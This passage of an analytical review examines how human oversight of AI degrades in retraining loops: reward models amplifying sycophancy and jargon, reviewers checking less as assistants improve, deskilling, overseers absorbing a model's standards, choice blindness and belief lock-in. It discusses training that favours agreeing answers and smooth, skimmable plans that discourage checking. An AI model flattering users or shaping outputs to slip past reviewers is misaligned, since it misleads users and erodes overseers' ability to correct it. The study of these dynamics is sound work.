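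The researchers also had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Overall, people mildly disliked the exaggerated features in these pairs (an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model tended to favour them (+0.36). Hardt's derivation assumes a model that can fit each output separately, but a real reward model has to generalise from limited comparisons and can easily use a feature like jargon as a shortcut. If it makes the same mistake every round, that mistake has the same effect as c, even if no reviewer shares it. Further training on pairs that labelled the exaggerated answer as worse reduced the models' disagreement with the human majority only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

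Some biases depend on what the user believes. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied how reward models score responses to users who are mistaken. For each prompt, they compared 64 responses that agreed with the user with 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

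Shapira and colleagues also proved that, if people's choices fit the reward model's formula, agreement gets the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one are positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. For example, if people choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative and correction scores higher. A developer also can't cancel a bias towards agreement by collecting prompts from both sides of a dispute, because overseers can favour agreement with whichever side the user takes.

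### Influence that varies between outputs

Even without a lasting bias, the ranking can go wrong if the displayed score sways reviewers more on some changes than on others. Hardt covers this case by letting both weights depend on the output x. The stable point becomes

f(x) = a(x)q(x)/(1 − b(x))

Each output now has its own multiplier. Suppose a is 0.2 throughout. A short change of quality 0.6 is easy to judge, so its b is 0.5. A long change of quality 0.4 is tedious to judge, so reviewers rely more on the displayed score and its b is 0.8. The short change's score settles at 0.12/0.5 = 0.24 and the long one's at 0.08/0.2 = 0.40. The worse change ends up with the higher score because the loop amplifies its score more.

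Hardt concludes that the ranking of alternatives by the stable signal survives retraining, and lists varying influence among the cases the theory covers. The convergence result extends to varying influence, but the ranking claim doesn't, because, as Hardt notes, the stable point may no longer be a uniform rescaling of the signal.

A penalty is more useful here than it was against a lasting bias. It replaces 1 − b(x) with 1 + δ − b(x), which makes the multipliers more alike. In this example, any δ above 0.4 restores the right order. But a developer who doesn't know how b varies can't tell how large δ should be, and a large penalty needs more data. No penalty corrects for variation in a(x). Retraining recovers only the product a(x)q(x), so an excellent change that reviewers can't assess looks the same as a poor one they assess well.

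### When quality drops out

If a is zero and b is below 1, the model's predictions shrink towards zero, and every output ends up with the same score. If a is 0 and b is 1, the update is

fₜ₊₁ = fₜ

and *every* model is stable. A model that assigned scores at random would get the same scores back from reviewers, apart from noise, and retraining would confirm them. As with Perdomo's forecaster, the records would show no fault in the model.

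If b stays at 1 but a is slightly positive, there is no stable point, because each score changes by aq every round. The ranking still keeps improving, since the accumulated quality eventually outweighs any starting error. This makes the loop far more useful than the one with a = 0, where the scores never change.

Hardt finds the same limit when developers train language models partly on text from earlier models. If a share λ of each round's data comes from the previous model and the rest is real, each round multiplies the model's distance from the real data by λ, so the model doesn't move when λ = 1. This corresponds to a = 1 − λ and b = λ.

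The loop converges with any fixed share of real data, and the share can even shrink, as long as the shares over all rounds add up to infinity. If the real share starts at 10% and halves every round, the total is only 20%, and about 81% of the starting error never goes away. Keeping old data in the pool slows convergence. If each round adds one part real data to nine parts generated data and discards nothing, halving the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the loop has already run.

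A loop can also be so close to the limit that the difference hardly matters. With a = 0.001 and b = 0.999, the stable point is q, which is perfect, but halving the starting error takes 693 rounds. That is nearly five months for a company that retrains every five hours, as Cursor does at its fastest, and almost 58 years for one that retrains monthly. In both cases, a developer who compared the model before and after the latest retraining would find almost no change.

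### Several stable points

Hardt lets a and b change over time, as long as the deployed model doesn't cause the change. If b also stays below 1 + δ by some fixed margin, two loops with different starting models end up on the same path. That guarantee fails if reviewers check less as they come to trust the model, because a then depends on the model. The next example extends Hardt's model and is not a result from Hardt.

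Suppose half of all changes have fluent descriptions, and average quality is 0.5 in both halves. Reviewers put weight a on their own assessment and 1 − a on the displayed score, and they add 0.01 for fluency as before. The stable score is then q for a plain change and q + 0.01/a for a fluent one. While the average displayed score is below 0.6, reviewers check carefully, and a is 0.2. Once it reaches 0.6, they check less carefully, and a drops to 0.025.

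This loop has two stable points. With careful reviewers, fluency adds 0.05 to a change's score, so the average score is 0.525, which is low enough to keep them careful. With relaxed reviewers, fluency adds 0.4, so the average is 0.70, which is high enough to keep them relaxed. A plain change of quality 0.6 beats a fluent one of quality 0.4 by 0.60 to 0.45 when reviewers are careful, but loses by 0.60 to 0.80 when they are relaxed.

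Which point the loop reaches depends only on where it starts. With the same reviewers and code, a first model with an average score of 0.55 leads to the good point, and one with an average of 0.65 leads to the bad one. The bias is essential to the bad point, because without it the average score would drift down towards 0.5 even with relaxed reviewers, and they would start checking again once it fell below 0.6.

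Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They plot the quality of people's decisions with a model's help against the quality of the model alone. Each new model is trained on those decisions, so it is better than the last if people improved on the model's answers and worse if they made them worse. Retraining is stable where the two qualities are equal. This can happen at several levels of quality, and a firm that can't measure the truth can't tell which level it has reached.

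Their experiment gives some reason for optimism. They asked 1,408 people to solve knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit) with suggestions from models of varying quality. People improved on the suggestions at many levels of quality, and the researchers estimate that such a loop would settle at about 92% of the best possible value. But knapsack solutions are unusually easy to check, since anyone can add up the values, yet people still sometimes submitted a worse solution than the one suggested.

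Whether a real group of reviewers has one stable point or two probably depends on how alike the reviewers are. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) models people who can check an AI's answers or accept them unchecked, and who find unchecked use more attractive when they see colleagues doing it. In a simplified version where everyone is alike, strong social pull can create two stable levels of checking. In the full simulation, where people differ in skill and experience, there was only one. As the social pull rose, checking fell smoothly from 29% of tasks to 0.2%, and it reached the same level whether people began with high or low trust. By contrast, *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) presents a model in which the skill people lose by relying on AI is enough by itself to produce two stable outcomes, one where everyone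 is still an expert and one where nobody is.

If reviewers differ as they do in Biswas's simulation, the sudden switch at 0.6 in the example above is unrealistic, and a loop might have just one stable point. That point could still be a bad one. In the simulation with the strongest social pull, everyone converged to a single level at which almost nobody checked.

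## Why do overseers check less as a model improves?

A reviewer who checks less as an AI assistant improves may be acting sensibly. Checking takes time, and the fewer errors the assistant makes, the less often a check finds one. Below a certain error rate, the time spent checking outweighs the benefit to the reviewer, even though the remaining errors matter for training.

### When a check stops paying

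Suppose checking a code change takes 5 minutes and catches 60% of errors, and each missed error takes 100 minutes to repair later. If a fraction e of changes contain an error, a check saves an average of 0.6 × 100 × e = 60e minutes of repairs. This exceeds the 5 minutes spent checking only if e is above 5/60, or about 8.3%. A reviewer can follow this rule without knowing the error rate or the catch rate by checking as long as more than one check in 20 finds an error.

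The table assumes that the reviewer never rejects a good change and approves everything unchecked once checking is no longer worthwhile. The last two columns show the results under the policy with the lower loss.

| Error rate | Minutes per change if checked | Minutes if unchecked | Cheaper policy | Changes approved with an error | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 20 | Check | 8% | 88% |
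| 10% | 9 | 10 | Check | 4% | 94% |
| 7% | 7.8 | 7 | Don't check | 7% | 100% |
| 2% | 5.8 | 2 | Don't check | 2% | 100% |

When the assistant's error rate improves from 10% to 7%, the share of changes that are released with an error rises from 4% to 7%. The reviewer is still better off, because the time saved on checks outweighs the extra repairs.

The developer loses more, because an assistant with a 7% error rate and one with a 2% error rate both get 100% approval, so training can't favour the better one. If the reviewer had kept checking, the approval rates would have been 95.8% and 98.8%, and about 500 reviews of each version would usually have distinguished them. A training loop that relied only on this feedback to improve the assistant would stall at an error rate just below one in twelve.

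The reviewer's calculation leaves out the value of the verdict as training data. Each check helps everyone who uses the next version, but the reviewer who spends the 5 minutes gets only a small share of that benefit. Other people may also lose some of the time that a missed error wastes. If 80 of the 100 minutes fall on a colleague, a self-interested reviewer stops checking once the error rate falls below 42%. High stakes have the opposite effect. If a missed error would take up 10,000 minutes of the reviewer's time, checking saves the reviewer time on average until fewer than one change in 1,200 contains an error.

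### Why scrutiny need not return

The reviewer estimates the error rate from checks, so once the checks stop, the reviewer may not notice that a later version makes more errors and should be checked again.

Missed errors eventually cause trouble, but often months later in someone else's work, where nobody traces them to the original change. The reviewer may therefore learn of too few to notice the decline. Suppose the reviewer learns of one missed error in ten. When the error rate was 7%, the reviewer's checks found about four errors per 100 changes. The reviewer then stopped checking, and a new version has an error rate of 15%. The reviewer now learns of 1.5 errors per 100 changes, about a third as many as before, even though the error rate has more than doubled.

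Bad luck can have the same effect. At an error rate of 12%, checking is worthwhile, but about one reviewer in 20 will find nothing in the first 40 checks. Those who then stop checking get no evidence that they were wrong. A reviewer who keeps checking an assistant that hardly needs it finds very little and learns to stop, so mistaken trust tends to last longer than mistaken suspicion.

This trap affects reviewers who treat their estimate as settled, and it mostly involves silent defects, which produce no failed test or other visible sign. Reviewers notice an obvious failure, such as a crash, without checking for it. A far-sighted reviewer would also keep making spot checks, especially after each new release, because a check provides information about later changes as well as the current one.

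### Why inspectors keep inspecting

Game theorists study a similar problem in which checking never stops completely. In an *inspection game*, an inspector decides whether to check, and the other player decides whether to break the rules. Suppose a human contractor writes the code changes. Cutting corners on a change saves the contractor 10 minutes but always introduces an error, and the contractor loses 50 minutes if caught. The reviewer's costs and catch rate are the same as before.

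If the reviewer never checked, the contractor would always cut corners, which would make checking worthwhile. But constant checking would stop the contractor from cutting corners, and the reviewer would then be wasting time. The only equilibrium is *mixed*, which means both players choose at random with fixed probabilities. The reviewer checks a third of the changes, because the contractor's expected penalty is then ⅓ × 0.6 × 50 = 10 minutes, the same time that cutting corners saves. The contractor cuts corners on one change in twelve, because at that rate the reviewer gains nothing by checking more or less. Doubling the penalty halves the checking, but the contractor still cuts corners on one change in twelve.

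This threshold is the same as in the calculation for the AI assistant, but here the checks continue. The difference comes from an assumption about what the reviewer knows. In equilibrium, the reviewer correctly anticipates how often the contractor cuts corners and doesn't need checks to find out. A reviewer of AI output can't work out the error rate from the assistant's incentives, and without checks has little information about it.

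The contractor also reacts to checking, whereas a deployed assistant stays the same until the next retraining. This difference matters less, because if reviewers always knew the assistant's current error rate, they would start checking again as soon as it rose above one in twelve, whatever the cause.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace concern about inattentive overseers to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its human operator is to step in when it fails. In the 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. People missed more of its failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. They did much better when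 monitoring was their only task, so this *complacency* seems to be at least partly a decision about where to direct limited attention.

Dell'Acqua formalized the idea in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and tested it on recruiters. In the model, a recruiter sees an AI's assessment of a candidate and can either follow it or put in effort that guarantees the right decision. Because effort is a burden, the recruiter makes it only when the assessment leaves enough doubt. A more accurate AI leaves doubt less often, so the recruiter corrects fewer of its errors.

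The net effect can be worse decisions. Suppose that half the candidates are suitable and that effort costs a tenth of what a right decision is worth. Dell'Acqua's formulas then give these results:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Cases where the recruiter just follows it | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 51% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 84% | 0.9% |

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the candidates' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each had a right answer. Some recruiters got no AI recommendations. The others got recommendations from an AI that was nearly perfect, right about 85% of the time, or right about 75% of the time, and they knew how accurate it was. The recruiters received feedback on the first 12 applications, and the main analysis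 covers the other 32.

Recruiters without AI made the right decision 72.3% of the time. The better AI raised this by about 2 percentage points and the worse AI by about 3, a difference that could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that also reflected the recruiters' confidence, those with the worse AI scored 0.2 points higher than those with the better AI, a borderline statistically significant difference.

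The effect on time was clearer, but it doesn't quite match the paper's title. Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application whether they had no AI or the better AI, and about 10 seconds longer with the worse AI. So the experiment gives stronger evidence that a mediocre AI makes people more careful than that a good AI makes them careless. The extra time also fell, from about 12 seconds in the first half of the main phase to 8 in the second.

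Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The two groups read almost the same description of their AI, apart from the stated accuracy and small wording changes such as "very well" instead of "well". Collins also points out that the better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, while recruiters using it were right about 74% of the time. If hiring good candidates were the only goal, the recruiters should have deferred to the AI more.

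An overseer's verdict is useful for retraining only if it adds something to what the AI already predicted. Recruiters followed the better AI's recommendation about 74% of the time and the worse AI's about 53%. If a developer retrained on these decisions, more of the data from the better AI's users would therefore repeat the AI's own recommendations.

### Programmers who thought they had checked

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the code-review example. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom described something like weighing the effort of checking against its likely benefit. One checked the AI's work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Another became careful again when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

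The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a silent defect that passed a set of automatic checks, and one with a visible defect that failed them and came with a comment explaining the problem. The order varied between participants. Participants could only submit solutions that passed the checks. They knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run their own examples or question the agent.

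In one task, for example, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. Of the 43 failures, 34 came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, though some of the difference must be time spent on the repair.

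In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks. In 23 cases this extra step was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five cases they had that evidence but didn't recognise what it meant.

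This complicates the earlier calculation, in which people either check or don't. Two-thirds of the agent's solutions in this experiment were defective, so checking was well worth the time, and most participants did check, but not very well. If we use their success rates as catch rates in the same formula, a 5-minute check at a 28% catch rate is worth the time only if the error rate is above 18%. At 51%, it is worth the time down to an error rate of just under 10%. As a model improves, a reviewer who checks badly therefore has reason to stop much sooner.

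The improvement between rounds is evidence that the decline is not inevitable. Before the second round, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to check afterwards (about 92% and 91% of cases), but more of their checks addressed a relevant risk, and they recognised the defect in 54% of cases instead of 31%. Their confidence barely changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and so may suspicion, since one participant thought the questions might contain a trap. The researchers could give this feedback because they had planted the defects, but outside a laboratory someone would need to know which solutions are defective.

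People in the experiment may also have stayed alert only briefly after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because only six people contributed the 11 cases.

Another reason for caution is that most of the contrast comes from the 9% catch rate after a correct solution, which may reflect chance more than fading attention. Participants caught about 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure. If a failure merely gave a brief boost, the catch rate should have returned to about 39% after a correct solution, not dropped to 9%.

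### Does relying on AI erode skill?

Overseers might also lose the ability to check. They would then catch a smaller share of errors, so checking would stop being worth the effort at a higher error rate. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

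*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI but used it only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). If code reviewers' catch rate fell by the same proportion, from 60% to about 47%, checking would stop being worthwhile at an error rate of 10.6% instead of 8.3%.

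The comparison was not randomised, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that seasonal variation or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. Venet Osmani, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points to the workload, which rose from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. The number of *advanced* adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

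*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and found no lasting loss of skill. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after they stopped, but the lasting gain almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations.

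The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a substantial loss, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%. The Polish situation is more relevant to retraining loops, because people who review an AI's work every day don't get time away from it to recover.

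### How approval habits change with experience

Gomes and McPeak, introducing an automatic review feature from the coding-tool company Cursor, write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests for permission. They give no figures, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions and can interrupt it at any time.

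People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

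That is plausible, but the interruption figures are weak evidence of careful monitoring. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one and has little reason to interrupt, so switching to automatic approval would by itself cause some rise in interruptions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* took the same figures to show that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

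In data from Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. This suggests that people don't simply concentrate on the hardest work, perhaps because it takes longer to check. If a complex change takes 15 minutes to check instead of 5, and the other numbers stay the same, checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of 25%.

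Selective monitoring can still be better than checking everything or nothing. Suppose one code change in five looks risky, and 20% of the risky-looking changes contain an error, compared with 4% of the rest. The overall error rate is then 7.2%, and a reviewer who treats all changes alike will stop checking, because checking everything takes 7.9 minutes per change, including repairs, compared with 7.2 minutes for repairs without checks. A reviewer who checks only the risky-looking changes catches a third of all errors, and the average time falls to 5.8 minutes per change, including one minute of checking.

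The feedback then contains useful verdicts on the risky-looking changes but nothing about the others, where 44% of the errors are. Retraining can reduce the error rate among the risky-looking changes until it, too, falls below one in twelve, and the reviewer then has no reason to check those either. Selective monitoring delays the point at which feedback stops helping but doesn't prevent it.

Training can also increase approvals by making changes *look* less risky. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop, though they don't report observing one. Tired overseers might approve a plan because its explanation reads smoothly. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful checking even less likely.

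## How do overseers come to judge by the model's own standards?

A reviewer who reads every line of every code change can still give poor feedback if the assistant has altered the reviewer's idea of good code. Suppose the assistant habitually writes error handling that hides failures instead of reporting them. After a few months, the reviewer may come to see such code as careful and reject changes that lack it. The reviewer's verdicts are then consistent and easy to predict, but they partly measure how closely each change resembles the assistant's earlier work.

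Experiments show that people can pick up a model's bias within a few hundred judgements, often without realising how much it has affected them. It is much less certain that whole groups of overseers get stuck with a false standard this way.

### Learning a bias from a model

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran one round of such a loop. They briefly showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces and asked whether the faces in each array were, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers labelled 65% of new arrays as sad.

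The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy (only 63% were right). When the researchers trained it on correct labels with 3% of them switched to "sad", it reproduced the 3% bias without exaggerating it. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight lean, it labelled every array as sad. When labels are unrelated to the faces, the best prediction is always the more common label. An overseer's slight bias therefore does the most damage when their judgement is otherwise close to guesswork.

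New participants then judged 300 arrays each. For each array, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the network's answer differed. The share of their *initial* answers that were "more sad" also rose, from 50% before they had seen any of the network's answers to 61% by the last of six blocks of trials.

Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such shift, partly because those answers were less biased. The label also mattered. When the researchers mislabeled the network's answers as another person's, the figure in the last block was only 55%, the same as when they mislabeled people's answers as an AI's.

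In the linear model of feedback, b is the weight of the deployed model's influence. Hiding the model's score until the reviewer has decided may not reduce b to zero. These participants decided on each array before they saw the network's answer, but their decisions still reflected what they had learned from its answers on earlier arrays.

Glickman and Sharot also had 120 people estimate what share of dots were moving right, with help from different algorithms. An algorithm that was always correct reduced the average error of people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points pushed their estimates up by about 2 points, and by about 5 in a follow-up where people worked only with that algorithm. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equal influence.

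The effect also appeared with a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced White men 85% of the time. After viewing such pictures, participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%.

The participants made quick judgements, and Glickman and Sharot don't establish how long the effect lasts. They also didn't retrain the network on the new participants' answers, so they tested only one round of the loop. A programmer who sees code fail has a source of correction besides the assistant, but code that works and is merely hard to maintain provides little correction.

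### Careful annotators can still adopt the model's labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found a larger effect on a task closer to giving feedback. Annotators assigned themes to quotes from community conversations. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels. When other annotators saw those labels as suggestions, the figure was 81–87%, whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI.

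Laziness doesn't seem to explain this. Annotators given suggestions spent longer on each quote (though they had an extra question to answer) and failed comprehension checks no more often than the others. They also reported more confidence in their answers.

The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels against the majority's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, but they scored 0.47 against the unassisted annotators' majority labels and 0.79 against the assisted annotators'. Some of the differences between the two sets of annotations would affect what a reader concluded from the data. For example, unassisted annotators found people "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 quotes, while assisted annotators found it in 19.

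The themes were open to interpretation, so some of GPT-4's labels may have been as defensible as the annotators' own. But retraining on labels that annotators took from GPT-4 would mostly train the model on its own judgments, as would retraining on the decisions of the recruiters who followed their AI's recommendations.

### Criteria that change during grading

Overseers often start without a settled standard and form one as they look at outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's work. The model had to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

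Five of the nine reinterpreted their criteria to fit the model's behaviour. Two of them, for example, first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to accept outputs in which *most* entities were proper nouns. The same five also wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, so their standards became stricter in some ways and looser in others. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*, and argue that nobody can completely settle the criteria before judging some outputs.

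The looser rule may have been sensible. But if an overseer keeps adjusting the pass mark to the model's usual output during retraining, a slow decline in all the outputs might go unrecorded, as it might with overseers who only compare outputs with each other.

The tool also had GPT-4 suggest criteria, and eight of the nine participants were pleased to find that the suggestions reflected what they wanted. GPT-4 may have guessed their standards well, or participants without a clear standard may have readily accepted a plausible one as their own. The study's results fit either explanation, because most participants saw the suggestions before writing down any criteria of their own.

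### Does reading AI text change people's taste?

Overseers also read AI text outside work. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue that models may shape people's behaviour before anyone records it as human data, so keeping AI text out of a training set wouldn't remove the influence. They acknowledge that the evidence for how much people hand decisions over to AI is uneven.

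The evidence that AI text changes what people prefer is indirect. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers composed a paragraph stating an opinion and then edited an AI-generated version. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph. People evidently accept AI's wording as their own readily, but the study doesn't show that earlier exposure to AI text made them prefer it.

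*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) varied whether its 47 participants could see an AI suggestion. When they could, their own writing became slightly more similar to the AI's in vocabulary, structure and sentiment. But the study measured how people wrote, and someone can borrow a phrase without changing their view of good writing.

Expertise may matter. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 516 college-educated readers favoured the writing quality of AI excerpts over human ones by odds of almost two to one, while another 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing favoured the human excerpts by odds of nearly eight to one. A developer who relies on general readers may therefore get feedback that already favours AI text, although those readers could easily have had the same tastes before chatbots existed.

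*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) comes closest to observing a change in standards. Expert writers who learned that they had preferred AI text in a blind comparison began to question their criteria for good writing. Some then put more weight on the writer's process and intentions, which would move their standards away from anything a model could satisfy. None of these four studies ran a direct test, which would expose some people to a lot of AI text over several months and then compare their blind ratings with those of people who had read little of it.

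### People may not notice that a preference isn't theirs

Overseers could resist adopting the model's standards if they noticed when a verdict no longer matched their own view. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would notice. Fifty annotators compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer the person had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. The annotators missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

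One annotator had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. The next page showed a different answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the annotator praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap *choice blindness*. Wu cites earlier experiments in which such swaps also changed people's voting intentions and their later choices between faces.

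Many of the annotators may not have cared much which answer was better. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, little better than chance, and they couldn't see the two answers side by side when explaining their choice. The experiment also secretly swapped verdicts, which a real assistant doesn't do. Still, it suggests that asking overseers to justify their verdicts is a weak safeguard, since people can fluently justify a verdict they never reached.

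Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges. Each model chose between two answers, gave its reasons, and then received a calm message saying that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

Some of this resistance depended on the models being able to reread their earlier reasons. When the first reply contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. Six models still rejected it almost every time. Open pressure worked much better than a false claim. When Wu reported a judge's choice correctly but pressed it to change, thirteen models changed their choice in a median of 91% of cases.

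Wu tested how unreliable verdicts affect training by reversing some of the labels in a public set of human comparisons and training two small reward models on the result. Reversing 16% of the labels at random halved one model's average gap between the scores of better and worse answers, and the other's halved at 33%. The usual measure of a reward model, how often it picks the better answer of a pair, was much less sensitive and fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of the labels reversed.

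Reversing half of the labels made them pure noise, and choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers then gave no better results than choosing at random. The reward model's scores for the chosen answers still rose with the number of candidates, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of two even if the scores are meaningless.

The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the clearest winners left the reward model largely intact, but reversing the closest 30% made it nearly useless. An overseer who had absorbed the assistant's standards would probably also err mostly on close comparisons, although those errors would all favour the assistant's style rather than reverse every verdict.

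### Counting the same evidence twice

In all these experiments, people learn from a model that isn't learning from them at the same time. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model what happens when the learning goes both ways. Their model has N agents, of which one is an AI and the other N − 1 are its users. All of them are trying to estimate an unknown number μ, which might be how good a certain style of code is. In each round:

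1. Every agent makes a new, noisy observation of μ and adds it to its private evidence.
2. Each user combines this private evidence with the AI's latest overall belief.
3. The AI combines its own private evidence with the users' latest overall beliefs.

Agents give more weight to beliefs held with more confidence, but they may discount each other's confidence. λ₁ is the AI's trust in each user, and λ₂ is each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means treating the belief as a tenth as precise as claimed.

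The mistake is that every agent treats the others as independent sources. A user's belief already includes what the AI said in an earlier round, but the AI counts it as new evidence and passes it back to the users, who count it again. On each round trip, a piece of evidence goes from the AI to N − 1 users, who discount it by λ₂, and returns from each of them to the AI, which discounts it by λ₁. Its weight is therefore multiplied by

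**(N − 1)λ₁λ₂**

If this product is at most 1, the agents' beliefs converge on the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows with every trip and overwhelms new observations, so the agents become ever more confident in a value that is almost certainly false. With N = 101, there are 100 users, so mutual trust of 0.1 gives a product of 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, and trust slightly above 0.1 is enough for lock-in.

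"False" here means not exactly true. The equations imply that the final belief is a weighted average of all the observations, with less weight on each successive round, and the agents can gather enough evidence to get nearly the right answer before they stop learning. Suppose N is 101, trust is equal in both directions, and the product is 1.1. Each round then counts about 5% less than the one before, and the final belief is typically off by only about 2% of the typical error in a single observation.

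This is dangerous because the users have stopped learning. In the same example, all the evidence from round 101 onwards makes up less than 1% of the final belief, however long the process continues. If a later version of the assistant wrote worse code, the users would barely react. If the early observations all shared the same error, later evidence would never correct it.

### Would people discount the echo?

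To avoid counting evidence twice, users would have to count only what was new in the AI's belief since they last consulted it. The developer would also have to remove from the users' feedback whatever those users had learned from the AI. Both are difficult because nobody can see anyone else's private evidence. Glickman and Sharot's participants underestimated how much a biased algorithm had affected them, so they would probably have done this badly.

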